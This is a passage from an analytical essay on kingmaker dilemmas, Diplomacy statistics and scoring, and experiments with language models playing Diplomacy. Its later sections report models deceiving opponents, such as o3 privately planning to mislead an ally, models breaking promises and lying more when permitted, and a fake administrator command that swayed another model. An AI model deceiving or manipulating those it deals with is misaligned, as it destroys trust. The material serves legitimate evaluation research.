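| She prefers Percival to Oliver | Take one counter from the heap of two | Percival |
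| She is indifferent and picks a move at random | Any of the three | Oliver, two times in three |

Bob Li based his theory on ranked places, as in the top row. Philip Straffin proposed a "revenge rule" for players who cannot win but can choose the winner. Changing what counts as losing can also remove the dilemma. *An Extension of the Normal Play Convention to N-player Combinatorial Games* (2019) studies games in which the player who cannot move is the only loser. Under this rule, Natalie would take the heap of two, Oliver would take the last counter, and Percival would lose.

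The kingmaker's expected choice also affects earlier moves. Suppose the heaps had been one and three, with Percival to move. Taking one counter from the larger heap would have made Natalie the kingmaker, and any other move would have given the game to Natalie or Oliver. So Percival could have won only if Natalie chose him, and he would have lost if she always took revenge on whoever moved before her.

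Bossert and colleagues found something similar among perfect shots who each fire once, in the order 1, 2, 3. They gave every player a mild dislike of one opponent, which matters only when everything else is equal. If everyone is still in the game when player 3's turn comes, player 3 is safe and will remove one opponent, and the dislike decides which. If player 3 dislikes player 2, player 2 will shoot player 3 before that turn comes, and players 1 and 2 survive. If players 2 and 3 both dislike player 1, player 1 will die and can only decide which of the other two survives. Player 3's free choice never appears in the record, because someone always shoots before it can arise. An evaluator who wants to see such choices may therefore have to start the game at player 3's turn, with all three players still in.

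### What a free choice reveals

When only first place counts, a kingmaker's choice doesn't affect its own payoff, like the choice between Y and Z that distinguished Anna from Carl. A steady preference for Oliver or Percival therefore has to come from something other than the payoffs, such as spite, gratitude or loyalty. Some elimination games build in such choices by letting eliminated players vote on the winner.

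To identify the motive, an evaluator has to control what happened earlier. Suppose a language model must choose between a player who kept a promise to it and one who broke a promise. Gratitude and revenge would both lead it to choose the first player. The evaluator can separate these motives by having the model choose between the promise-keeper and a player it has had no dealings with in some games, and between the promise-breaker and such a player in others. A preference for a former ally who can no longer help would suggest loyalty. Testing for general spite would require a further option, such as a draw that denies victory to everyone.

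A kingmaker might also be thinking about the next game. In *So Long Sucker*, De Carufel and Jerade (2024) analyze a board game that four mathematicians and economists, including Nash and Shubik, invented in 1950. Players need to make deals to get ahead, but they don't have to keep them. De Carufel and Jerade note that betrayal may benefit a player when people meet only once, while a reputation for trustworthiness matters when they meet again. Punishing a traitor could therefore help a player in later games. Evaluators can remove this incentive by running single games in which players have new names and no memory of earlier games, provided the model believes that no later game will follow. If the model still punishes traitors, that points to a disposition.

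Rewarding second place is a more serious problem, because it can give a player a stake in a choice that looks neutral. *So Long Sucker* has one version in which only the last player left wins, and another in which the first player eliminated scores one point, the next scores two, and so on up to four. A player with no hope of winning has a reason to stay in longer only in the second version. Some scoring systems for Diplomacy also reward second place. The evaluator therefore has to check that the kingmaker finishes in the same place whichever option it takes. Natalie comes second if Oliver wins and third if Percival does, so her choice isn't neutral if places count. Even when they don't count, a model may assume that they do unless told otherwise.

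The model may also fail to recognize that it has lost. Propp raised this problem with theories like Li's and Straffin's, which require players to see to the end of the game. He asked why anyone who could see that they were bound to lose would be playing. A model that mistakes a lost position for a winnable one may help one opponent for purely strategic reasons. The remedy is to use positions one or two moves from the end and ask the model who will win after each option. Only choices for which it predicts the results correctly should count as evidence about its values.

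Finally, some choices are close to random, and random choices do not always give each player an equal chance of winning. If Natalie picks among her three moves blindly, Oliver wins two times in three. Suppose a model in her position makes Oliver the winner in 15 games out of 20. With even odds, chance would produce at least 15 such results about 2% of the time. With odds of two in three, it would do so about 30% of the time, so the record would be no evidence of a preference. A better test offers exactly one move for each winner and varies the players' names, their seats and the order in which the moves appear.

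A clear result from such a test shows only the direction of a preference, not its strength. Like the mild dislikes in the three-way duel, the preference may matter only when nothing else is at stake. A model that rewards a loyal ally when it loses no points by doing so might betray the same ally to gain one point. The evaluator can measure the preference's strength by making the model give up points to act on it, then raising the number until the model chooses differently.

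## Diplomacy among people: what the map and the scoring formula do

In a three-way duel, a player's best target depends on how well the others shoot and who fires next. In the board game Diplomacy, the best target also depends on where everyone starts. Allan Calhamer published the game in 1959, and people have since played it at home, by mail, online and in tournaments. Records of their play cover thousands of games, with results for every seat under many scoring rules.

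Seven players each take one of the great powers of 1901: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Each of the 34 supply centers lets its owner keep one army or fleet. Russia starts with four centers and the others with three, which leaves 12 for anyone to take. A player who holds 18 centers wins the game, which is called a *solo*. The surviving players can also end the game by agreeing to a draw. Before each move the players talk, often in private, and the rules do not enforce any promises they make. Then everyone writes orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. There are no dice, and all units are equally strong, so an army can dislodge a defender only if another unit supports the attack. That unit often belongs to another player.

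### Seven unequal seats

Burton, in *The Statistician*, counted solos in 10,953 games. Players could negotiate freely in 5,492 of them and could communicate only through their moves in 4,878. The data on draws come from 635 games from before September 1995, most played by email. Self analyzed these games in *Lies, Damn Lies and Diplomacy*, using counts that The Diplomatic Pouch, an online magazine, published alongside it. The World Diplomacy Database records eliminations in about 10,300 tournament and league games between 1975 and 2024.

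| Country | Solo, full negotiation | Solo, no negotiation | Share in a draw | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 6.0% | 6.0% | 20% | 34% |
| England | 6.8% | 7.3% | 28% | 21% |
| France | 7.7% | 13.0% | 29% | 13% |
| Germany | 6.5% | 9.7% | 19% | 27% |
| Italy | 4.6% | 5.6% | 17% | 22% |
| Russia | 8.3% | 7.0% | 19% | 24% |
| Turkey | 6.8% | 10.1% | 26% | 24% |

Just under half of the games with full negotiation ended in a solo, so an even split would give each country a solo in 6.7% of those games. Russia won nearly twice as often as Italy. When players could not talk, Russia fell below the average and France won most often. A country's advantage seems to depend on the other rules too, although the two kinds of game may attract different people.

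Austria is vulnerable because it is in the middle of the map. Italy, Germany and Russia border it, and Turkey competes with it for the unowned centers in the Balkans. Its home center Trieste is next to Italy's home center Venice, the only place on the map where the home centers of two powers touch. Several neighbors can therefore attack Austria within the first year or two, and it was eliminated in about a third of the tournament games.

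England is an island, France has the Atlantic behind it, and Turkey sits in the southeastern corner, so each has fewer directions to defend. Self found that these three were almost 50% more likely than the others to share in a draw, presumably because they are harder to eliminate. The tournament figures only partly support that explanation. France was rarely eliminated, but Turkey was eliminated as often as Russia and slightly more often than Italy. Tournament games often stop at a time limit, which may be one reason the two sets of records differ.

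The time limit also favors some seats. In games with full negotiation, Russia's solos took a median of 10 game years and England's took 12. If an organizer stops play early, England loses more of its chances to solo than Russia does.

### Why neighbors make good allies and early victims

The map has a *stalemate line* that separates 17 centers in the north and west from 17 in the south and east. Defenders on either side can usually hold it against attacks from the other. England, France and Germany lie on one side and Italy, Austria and Turkey on the other, while Russia has home centers on both. Seventeen centers aren't enough to win, so a winner has to cross the line, and most winners first take nearly everything on their own side. For England, that means taking the home centers of France and Germany.

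Burton calculated how often each country won in the games that a particular rival survived.

| Country | Solos in all games | When this neighbor or near rival survived | When this distant power survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 7.0% | 3.3% (France) | 11.0% (Austria) |
| France | 10.3% | 3.2% (England) | 15.4% (Turkey) |
| Austria | 5.9% | 1.1% (Turkey) | 9.5% (England) |
| Turkey | 8.3% | 1.9% (Austria) | 13.3% (England) |

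A distant survivor probably helps the winner by distracting the powers that could otherwise stop it. The figures do not prove that eliminating a neighbor causes a win, because a player who is winning anyway will also overrun its neighbors. But the contrast between near and distant powers is what one would expect from the map. Burton advises someone playing England to go ahead and ally with Germany, but to remember that winning will probably require betraying it.

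The same neighbors make useful allies early on. Only nearby units can support an attack, and peace on a shared border frees units to fight elsewhere. England and France shared 101 of Self's 320 drawn games, more than any other pair, partly because each tends to survive anyway. But they also accounted for 17 of the 76 draws between two players. Two-way draws were less than half as common as three-way draws, which Self attributes to the difficulty of reaching 17 centers each without someone taking an 18th.

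If a player allies with France while playing England and attacks it ten turns later, both decisions may therefore result from playing England. Many other players would do the same in that position, so consensus is high in Kelley's terms, and the betrayal is weak evidence that the player is treacherous.

### Reputation and the record

Win rates reflect players' strategies as well as the map, because players know the rates, or at least each country's reputation, and choose their strategies accordingly. David Hood looked at 82 online tournament and league games in the players' magazine Diplomacy World (2020). Many tournament players believe that an early war between Austria and Italy lets Russia and Turkey overrun them both, and none of Italy's three most popular openings in these games was an attack on Austria. Austria had the top score in 8.1 games and Italy in only 4.3 (the fractions come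 from ties), and Hood wondered whether the friendship helped Austria much more than Italy.

If so, part of Italy's poor record comes from a custom among players, which could change even if the map stayed the same. Other reputations may be self-defeating. For example, players who expect Turkey to be hard to dislodge later have a reason to attack it early, which could lower its survival rate. The records are not enough to separate such effects from those of geography.

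Organizers try to even out the advantages of playing different countries. *North American Face to Face Tournament Scoring Systems* (Birsan, 2003) surveyed 16 events, and the organizers of ten did not want anyone to play the same country twice. One formula printed in *Diplomacy World* added two points for playing Italy and subtracted two for playing England or France.

### One final board, three scores

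Most tournament games end without a solo, so organizers need a formula to compare the results. The World Diplomacy Database's *Scoring System* page lists about 50. Suppose a game stops when England has 12 centers, Russia 9, Turkey 8 and Italy 5, and the other three powers are out. Three well-known formulas each divide roughly 100 points:

- *Draw-size scoring* gives every survivor an equal share, or 100 ÷ 4 = 25.
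- *Sum of squares* gives each player a share in proportion to the square of their centers. The squares are 144, 81, 64 and 25, which add up to 314, so England gets 100 × 144 ÷ 314 = 45.9.
- *C-Diplo*, a French formula that Harris, in *C-Diplo*, describes, gives one point for playing, one per center, and bonuses of 38, 14 and 7 for the top three places. England gets 1 + 12 + 38 = 51.

| Player | Centers | Draw-size | Sum of squares | C-Diplo |
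|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 12 | 25 | 45.9 | 51 |
| Russia | 9 | 25 | 25.8 | 24 |
| Turkey | 8 | 25 | 20.4 | 16 |
| Italy | 5 | 25 | 8.0 | 6 |

Under C-Diplo, the three eliminated players also get a point each. A solo is worth 100 points under all three formulas, but when nobody solos, the formulas reward different moves.

| Next event | Player | Draw-size | Sum of squares | C-Diplo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
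| England takes one center from Turkey | England | 0 | +6.3 | +1 |
| Russia takes two centers from England | Russia | 0 | +13.2 | +26 |
| Turkey takes all five of Italy's centers | England | +8.3 | −9.3 | −24 |

Under draw-size scoring, center counts don't affect the score as long as the same players survive. Eliminating Italy raises each of the other three players' scores from 25 to 33.3, so England has a reason to help Turkey eliminate Italy. Under the other two formulas, England should defend Italy, because Turkey would otherwise take the lead with 13 centers. An observer might call England ruthless in one tournament and loyal in another, even though the position and the player's wish to score well were the same in both.

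The formulas also differ in how much they reward betraying an ally. With sum of squares, England gains 6.3 points by taking a center from Turkey. Harris describes an experienced player who finishes a C-Diplo game with 11 centers while a novice ally has 10. The expert gets 50 points and the novice 25, so the expert only needs to stay one center ahead and can leave the ally alone. Harris says the expert would have to attack the novice under British systems that reward large totals more steeply. But C-Diplo gives a large reward for betrayal to a player just behind the leader. Russia gains 26 points by taking two centers from England because that puts it in first place.

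Other events have rewarded elimination more directly. Two tournaments in Birsan's survey, Conquest and KublaCon, awarded two points for each power that was out of the game.

### "Win only" and "strong second"

Players have argued for decades about what someone who cannot win should aim for. Calhamer's 1974 article *Objectives Other Than Winning* described two schools. "Win only" players thought the next best result was a draw, shared equally among the survivors. "Strong second" players also gave credit for finishing second, at least with ten or so centers, and some preferred it to a draw.

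Calhamer sided with the win-only school. He argued that a player with 18 units against a divided 16 could generally go on to conquer the whole board, so nobody else had really survived. He also pointed out that the leader can help another player into second place and still win, whereas a draw rules out the win. Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum* adds that the leader can promise second place to the most dangerous rival and will keep the promise, because doing so sacrifices nothing. That makes the offer unusually credible in a game without binding promises.

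Calhamer's example is a postal game in which three players had 17, 11 and 6 centers. The player with 11 could have secured second place by giving the leader a center, which would have ended the game at 18–10–6, but he played only for a win or a draw. The player with 6 was willing to settle for second place but could not get it, because attacking the player with 11 would have let the leader win at once. So the two weaker players joined forces and eventually got a three-way draw. Their moves alone would not have shown that the player with 11 held out because of what he wanted from the game, and the player with 6 because he had no better option.

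Calhamer admitted that equal draws have a drawback too, because three or four players may stop trying to win and simply eliminate the rest. Raising the value of a draw encourages them to do this from the start, while lowering it gives players less reason to unite against a leader.

One argument for rewarding places is that finishing high is an achievement. Calhamer conceded that holding ten centers at the end seems better than going out early. Arkenstone Publishing agrees with him about the rules but accepts that a runner-up will still be pleased to have beaten five people. Rewarding places also helps rank players in a tournament, since most would tie for last if only solos earned points. For this reason, David Maletsky, writing in Diplomacy World, accepts scoring formulas as tiebreakers, though he regards the solo as the only true object of the game.

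The official rules are less clear-cut than the win-only school suggests. In the same issue, Luiz Neto traces a "short game" through the rulebooks from 1961 until the 2000 edition. It let players set a time limit, after which the player with the most pieces won. In 1974, Calhamer himself devised a tournament score for unfinished games. Agar adapted it in *The National Diplomacy Championship Finals 1995* for an event where scores depended on every player's center total.

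Some scoring formulas have made second place attractive even when a draw was possible. At DixieCon, a player with 16 centers who finished second to a solo winner got 134 points, while a player with five centers in a four-way draw got 126. Birsan concluded that it could be in a large runner-up's interest not to stop a win. But with the same number of centers, a player got 36 points more from a four-way draw than from second place. Each center was worth four points, so second place scored higher only if it brought the player at least ten more centers than the draw would have. Five extra centers were enough to beat a five-way draw, and two were enough to beat a six-way draw. Second place scored higher than a seven-way draw even without extra centers.

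Brandon Fogel, who helped design a newer formula called Tribute, thinks the dispute comes from different ideas of the game. Hood, who runs DixieCon, sees the stalemate line as the central challenge and so values the solo far above having the most centers. Fogel sees the game as a contest for power and wants to reward whoever gets the most. Writing in Diplomacy World, he concluded that neither view was wrong and that their scoring systems defined different games.

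### Do people play differently under different formulas?

Much of the evidence is players' testimony. Harris reports that under C-Diplo the others gang up on any alliance that pulls ahead, so the lead keeps changing. When British players first encountered the formula in 1998, some complained that they had been leading until someone gave away centers in the last season and made another player the winner. Harris suspected that the complainers had been poor diplomats, but a formula that rewards first place so heavily also gives a lot of power to a player who can't win but can decide who does. In Diplomacy Across the Board's *How to Play Diplomacy (part 3)*, the blog's editor, Heathley Baines, writes that draw-based scoring makes people play for survival and that counting centers makes them grab what they can near the end.

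Organizers act as though this is true. The Diplomatic Pouch's *The Cascade Summit Scoring System* advises entrants to avoid being eliminated or, failing that, to be eliminated very late. Birsan found that the Origins tournament kept the details of its scoring formula secret so that players would not try to calculate their scores during a game.

Fogel's article has some of the few actual comparisons. Under Tribute, each survivor gets one point per center and an equal share of 66 points. The leader also normally takes one point from every other survivor for each center it holds above six. On the board above, England would get 46.5, Russia 19.5, Turkey 18.5 and Italy 15.5. Second place scores little more than fourth, so a junior ally has a strong reason to demand an equal share of the lead.

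In one online league that used both formulas in the same season, ties for first place were more common under Tribute than under sum-of-squares. At Weasel Moot, a Chicago club's tournament, five of the seven first-round games under Tribute ended in such a tie. Tribute games without a time limit also lasted about two game years longer than games under the other formulas.

There were other possible causes besides the formula. Many players at Weasel Moot said they were satisfied with a score in the 20s because they only needed to finish in the top seven to qualify for the final and did not want to look dangerous in the next round. Fogel thought this reasoning would have appealed to players under other formulas too. How a tournament combines scores from several games can also affect risk-taking. NADF's *World DipCon 2025 Tournament Rules and Scoring* (2024) counted each player's best two of three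 qualifying games, so one disastrous gamble might not hurt a player's qualifying result.

Players may also have copied one another. In the online league, one of the seven Tribute games before Weasel Moot ended in a shared lead, compared with three of the six afterward. Fogel suggests that people discovered the strategy at the tournament, but chance would produce a difference that large in this direction about one time in five. Another event, which used a formula based on final rank, had even more shared leads than the time-limited Tribute games. The samples are small, and the events differed in their players and time limits, so these comparisons are only weak evidence of how much the formula itself changed the results.

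*Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring* (nopunin10did, 2019) examined a separate set of 179 games and found no clear relationship between how many powers had been eliminated and whether someone had won alone. This is relevant to the complaint that draw-size scoring makes players target weak powers, because it fits the view that eliminating those powers improves a player's share of a draw without bringing a solo win closer. But all 179 games used draw-size scoring, so they cannot show whether the same players would have spared those powers under another formula.

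## Diplomacy among language models

Records of human play rarely show how one person would act in the same seat under two sets of rules. With language models, a researcher can make this comparison as often as the budget allows. In its 2025 games, Every made few such comparisons, but some of the same people later ran more controlled experiments.

### The schemer and the peacemaker

The company Every ran dozens of games of Diplomacy between language models, some of them 36 hours long. R1 opened one game with the message "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." Claude continued to prefer peace "even when it meant certain defeat." Playing Italy, o3 told Germany (Gemini 2.5 Pro) that they were allies while working to bring Germany down.

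The country the model was playing may explain part of that threat. The Black Sea lies between Russia and Turkey, which often fight over it from the first turn, and a model playing France would have no reason to mention it. Every's published rules do not cover how countries were assigned to models. Firstpost counted 15 games, which would be an average of about six for each of the 18 models, too few to play all seven countries even once. With three dozen games, the average model would have played each country about twice.

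The published rules mention only one way for a game to end, when a power reaches 18 centers. Yet Firstpost describes a game in which o3 persuaded Claude to desert Gemini 2.5 Pro by proposing a four-way draw, then eliminated Claude and won. Survivors can agree to a draw in ordinary Diplomacy, and Claude may have assumed they could here. If they couldn't, o3 may have lied about the rules or misunderstood them too, and its messages could have been the same either way. The model's private diary is better evidence of its intent. In another episode, o3 wrote in the diary that it had deliberately misled Germany and was ready to "exploit German collapse."

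How to read these episodes also depends on the models' instructions. Alex Duffy explains in *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (2025) that each model kept a diary and rated every rival from −2 (enemy) to 2 (ally). The first version of the academic paper on the project, by Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), includes a full set of prompts. These gave each model the goal of "world domination" and the advice to "Expand aggressively." The prompt for writing orders added "Nothing else will do" to the objective of 18 centers.

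Every may have worded the prompt differently in June. If the wording was similar, R1's aggression was hardly the "unprompted" behavior Duffy described, and o3's scheming was one way of doing what the prompt required. Claude's peaceful play went against the prompt, so it is better evidence of a disposition. But Claude may have thought that survival or a draw had some value, or may have failed to see how to win. And if only a win counts, a player with no chance of winning loses nothing by staying loyal.

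### France against six copies of a small model

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) held much more constant. Each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral. The games ended by the game year 1925 at the latest. France was eliminated least often in human tournaments, so these games may provide little evidence of how a model acts when it is at risk of elimination.

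Duffy and colleagues scored each game as follows:

*score = years alive + centers at the end + years saved by winning early*

The published scores fit this formula if years count from 1900.

| Result for France | Years alive | Centers | Years saved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminated in 1910 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Survives to 1925 with one center | 25 | 1 | 0 | 26 |
| Survives to 1925 with 17 centers | 25 | 17 | 0 | 42 |
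| Wins in 1925 with 18 centers | 25 | 18 | 0 | 43 |
| Wins in 1910 with 18 centers | 25 | 18 | 15 | 58 |

Surviving one more year is worth as many points as one more center. Winning in the final year is worth only one point more than finishing with 17 centers, although the prompt treats the first as success and the second as failure.

This mismatch can reverse the best choice. Suppose France has eight centers in 1920 and would keep them until 1925 by honoring its alliances, for a score of 33. If it attacks an ally instead, it will either win in 1924, for a score of 44, or be eliminated in 1922, for a score of 22. Attacking raises France's expected score only if the attack succeeds more than half the time. But a model that takes "Nothing else will do" literally should attack even with a one-in-ten chance of winning. The printed prompts do not mention the score, so a model that follows its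 instructions may look reckless and finish low in the ranking.

The prompts give the year in which the game will end, so a model can work out that its allies will have no time to retaliate if it betrays them on the last turn.

Average scores ranged from 41.2 for o3 to 29.4 for Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 40.6, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.5. The top six models were within about three points of one another, which is roughly the margin of error for each, so the benchmark separates strong players from weak ones but does not reliably rank the leaders.

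### Which promises the models broke

Duffy and colleagues measured reliability in eight games for each of four models. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the promises in France's messages, and a second copy judged whether France's next orders kept them. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2.

Some kinds of promise are harder to keep than others, and the models made them in different proportions. Joint attacks accounted for 48% of Kimi K2's promises but only 5% of Mistral-Small's. The last column of the table adjusts for this by calculating each model's overall rate as if it had made Gemini's mix of promises.

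| Model | Promises not to attack | Promises to stay neutral | Promises of a joint attack | Promises of support | All, with Gemini's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 48% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | 48% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 34% |

After the adjustment, Kimi K2 no longer stands out from Mistral-Small and Qwen3, but Gemini still does. Gemini and Kimi K2 differ mostly in how often they broke promises not to attack. Kimi K2 did so more than twice as often as Gemini, while the two models were almost equally unreliable about joint attacks.

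Gemini's restraint does not seem to have hurt it much, since it scored only about one point less than Kimi K2 from the same seat. Gemini can't have been passive, because a France that only kept its three original centers would have scored 28. If the game had forced successful players to break their word, two equally successful models should have broken it about equally often. They didn't, which is some of the best evidence in the study for a difference in disposition. Gemini may have avoided promising peace to the countries it planned to attack, but that would also be a stable difference in how it plays.

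The messages also differed in tone. Duffy and colleagues ran the messages from 20 games per model through a program that classifies emotion. Qwen3 became more aggressive as the game went on, while Kimi K2's aggression started high and leveled off. Gemini and Mistral-Small stayed mild throughout. Most models also rated their relationships with other players much lower as they gained centers. Claude Opus 4 was the exception, which fits Every's description of Claude, although a model can still attack a player it rates as friendly in its diary.

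### Broken promises that need no treachery

All four models broke most of their promises of support and joint attacks. Duffy and colleagues think the models may understand the strategic drawbacks of keeping a promise, since they keep promises that are easy to keep and break those that would limit their freedom. But all four models behaved alike, which Kelley calls high consensus, and that points first to the situation. The prompts suggest a simpler explanation. They list each unit's legal moves and the ways it can support the player's own units, but not the ways it can support another country's units, so a model that had promised to support an ally had to work out the order itself.

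Many models struggled with orders, and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of them as invalid. If a retry also failed, the software ordered the unit to hold its position. The second judge treated failure to act as a broken promise, so a model that tried to help an ally but wrote the order incorrectly could count as a traitor. The same default makes a model that writes invalid orders look faithful when it has promised peace, because a unit that holds cannot invade anyone. Under one early prompt, Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 59% of the time.

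Memory is another possible cause of broken promises. After each round of talks, the model wrote a summary for later use. According to the prompt, it would not see the full negotiations when it wrote its orders, so the model could break a promise because the summary omitted it. The model was also instructed to record which agreements it intended to fulfill. These notes could help separate planned betrayals from mistakes, but the published rates are based only on messages and orders.

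*When Agents Lie*, from a 2026 workshop, makes that separation in simpler repeated games. Each model states a private plan, makes a public announcement, and then acts. In the conditions with the most deception, the models had privately planned to break more than 90% of the announcements they broke, so most of these were not errors or changes of mind. But the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another.

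The AI judges are a further source of uncertainty. Duffy and colleagues checked them on 50 messages by comparing three copies of GPT-4o with different amounts of randomness in their answers. The copies agreed 84% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance, was 0.5:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

These figures imply that chance alone would have produced 68% agreement, so the judges' actual agreement was halfway between chance and perfect. That is moderate at best for copies of one model, which may also make the same mistakes. No human checked their answers.

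*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a better check. Three of the researchers labeled 128 messages, then compared their labels with those of several AI judges. Agreement was high for apologies and compliments but lower for reasoning and plans about moves. It improved greatly when the judges received detailed instructions and examples. Broken promises are probably harder to judge than compliments, because the judge must understand both the message and the board.

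Random errors by the judges would make the models look more alike than they are, so the real gap between Gemini and Kimi K2 could be larger than the measured one. Systematic errors are more worrying, because the judges were told to count phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as possible commitments. A model that often suggests plans could therefore be counted as breaking more promises than a model that says little, just because its partners declined.

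Eight games per model is also a small sample. Each game contains many promises, but they are not independent, because one war can break several at once. Among the four models, Kimi K2's rate varied least from game to game. Duffy and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

### Opponents, neighbors and instructions

The models with different records of keeping promises all played France. Other results from the project show how much a single model's behavior can change with its circumstances.

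Kimi K2 is the most striking example. Playing France against Devstral-Small, it demanded that Italy withdraw two armies and threatened "war with a French boot on your throat." Italy complied, but Kimi K2 still invaded it in the spring of 1908. In another game, Kimi K2 played Turkey and o3 played neighboring Russia. When o3 demanded Constantinople, one of Turkey's home centers, in return for a ceasefire, Kimi K2 handed it over despite having a defensible position. Russia kept attacking and eliminated Turkey in 1905. As Turkey was being eliminated, Kimi K2 gave o3 intelligence about Italy.

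Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi K2 dominates weak opponents and submits to strong ones. That would be a conditional disposition, like that of the bully in Mischel's example. But Kimi K2's country, its military strength and the stage of the game changed along with its opponent, so these two episodes cannot show which difference mattered. France was a growing power in the first game, while Turkey was under attack in the second.

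The models also broke more promises to their immediate neighbors. A winner usually needs its neighbors' centers, as the human records show. France can't reach Turkey in the first few years, so it has little chance to break a promise of peace to Turkey. Part of the pattern would therefore appear among players of any character.

Instructions also had a large effect. Duffy and colleagues thought the models were too passive, so they rewrote the prompts three times and counted how often Mistral-Small ordered a unit to hold.

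| Prompt | Example of the wording | Hold orders |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 58.9% |
| First revision | "Support YOUR OWN attacks first" | 45.8% |
| Second revision | "Nearly every hold is a wasted turn" | 40.8% |
| Third revision | "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE" | 24.1% |

The third revision also told the model that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards" and required it to plan at least one capture. With this prompt, Devstral-Small won 9 games out of 10 as France, up from 3 out of 10 with the baseline prompt. Chance would produce a difference that large only about one time in 50. An observer might call the model cautious after seeing it play only with the baseline prompt, or aggressive after seeing it only with the revised one. The new prompt also gave more examples of support orders, and the models' orders succeeded more often, so some of the extra wins probably came from greater skill.

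Permission to lie can affect models as much as encouragement to lie. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a game about sustainability in which models announced what they would do on the next turn. The models' actions contradicted 44% of their announcements without permission to lie and 65% with it. Most of the increase came from models that named one target and attacked another. The 44% figure suggests that models will mislead one another without permission, but some of those contradictions may be changes of plan.

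Duffy and colleagues compared o3 and Kimi K2 with and without negotiation. o3 outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points when the players couldn't negotiate (p = 0.021), but by only 0.65 points when they could, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.79). Other players had rated o3 warmly even when it had a large army, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies.

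This is almost the opposite of how Every described o3, but the evidence for it is weak. A rough calculation from the two p-values shows that chance would produce a change at least as large as the one from 0.65 to 3.1 more than a third of the time. Even if the change is real, negotiation might have helped Kimi K2 rather than hurt o3.

### Replaying one moment

A full game is a poor way to find out why a model did something, because a small difference in the first year can lead to a completely different board ten years later. Duffy and colleagues therefore developed critical state analysis. They save a game at an important moment, change one thing, and let the models negotiate and write orders for a single turn. They replay that turn from the saved position between 30 and 120 times. This requires processing about one-eightieth as much text as the same number of full games, and 120 replays cost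 less than $10.

The researchers used the method to test persuasion. In the spring of 1920, Turkey was everyone's enemy and had one turn to improve its relationships. Three models took turns playing Turkey, and Mistral-Small played everyone else. The researchers told the model playing Turkey which approach to use, such as reasoning, a sincere apology or a lie, and tested each approach 20 times. Apologies and lies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command to obey succeeded 31% of the time. Since the researchers assigned the lies, the experiment measured only how well each model could persuade and how easily Mistral-Small gave way.

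The same method could show why Kimi K2 gave up Constantinople. An evaluator could save the position in which o3 demanded the city and replay it with Devstral-Small as Russia, sending the same demand. If Kimi K2 still gave up the city, o3's strength would not be the reason, and Kimi K2's losing position would be a more likely explanation. If it refused, the evaluator could hide the opponents' names and vary the wording to find out what Kimi K2 was responding to. The evaluator could also have other models play Turkey from the same position. If most of them gave up Constantinople too, Kimi K2's choice would be weak evidence of its own disposition.

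Replays have their own weaknesses. A model that takes over mid-game inherits another model's diary and promises, and may continue in the same style. Duffy and colleagues noticed that past orders influenced Devstral-Small's new ones, and its orders improved when they removed the history from the prompt. An evaluator could also choose an unusual moment and mistake the response for a general habit. A single turn can't show whether a model will stay loyal for ten years, or whether it is giving up a center now as part of a longer plan.

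### Rules that pay players to disarm

All these games kept the goal of conquering 18 centers. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, changed the goal itself. At the end of each year, a player receives one welfare point for every center that it doesn't use to maintain an army or fleet:

*welfare points for the year = centers − units*

The game lasts a fixed number of years, nobody wins, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible. A player with five centers earns nothing that year if it has five units, but four points if it has one. In ordinary Diplomacy, one player's success always comes at the others' expense. In this version all seven can do well together, so only their absolute payoffs matter.

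Peace is still risky. Suppose two neighbors have five centers each and no units, so each earns five points a year. If one builds two armies, it gives up two points that year. It can then seize two undefended centers, disband the armies and earn seven points in every later year. The attack raises its total score if at least two later years remain and nobody retaliates.

Mukobi and colleagues proved that the threat of retaliation can keep the peace on a simplified map with six or more players. Each player takes one neutral center, and all of them disarm in an agreed year. If anyone breaks the agreement, the others rearm and take the offender's centers. No player can then gain by breaking the agreement alone, unless the players disarm two years before the end of the game, when an attacker has time to seize centers but the others don't have time to punish it. Disarming earlier gives everyone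 more points but only works if the players can organize a punishment.

Six language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, then played both versions on the full map, usually in five ten-year games per condition. Players took fewer centers from one another under the welfare rules than under the standard ones. Most of the models disarmed together and achieved high total welfare.

This direct comparison of the same models under different rules suggests that the standard rules cause much of the fighting in ordinary Diplomacy. The prompts had to change with the rules, so the models may have responded partly to the wording. These models are also more than three years old, and newer ones may plan further ahead and respond differently to either set of rules.

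The main welfare results came from *mirror matches*, in which every player is a copy of the same model. A model that disarms among copies of itself may be peaceable, or it may not have noticed that disarming is dangerous. Mukobi and colleagues also wrote strategies designed to exploit peaceful players, and most of the models were highly vulnerable to them. This suggests that at least some of the peace came from a lack of foresight.

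The welfare rules could still help an evaluator study dispositions. Under the standard rules, weakening a rival usually helps the attacker, so ambition and spite lead to the same moves. Under the welfare rules, a player that keeps an army just to harm a neighbor gives up a point every year. If the player has nothing to gain and doesn't need to defend itself or punish an attack, spite becomes a plausible explanation.

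### Newer models and other countries

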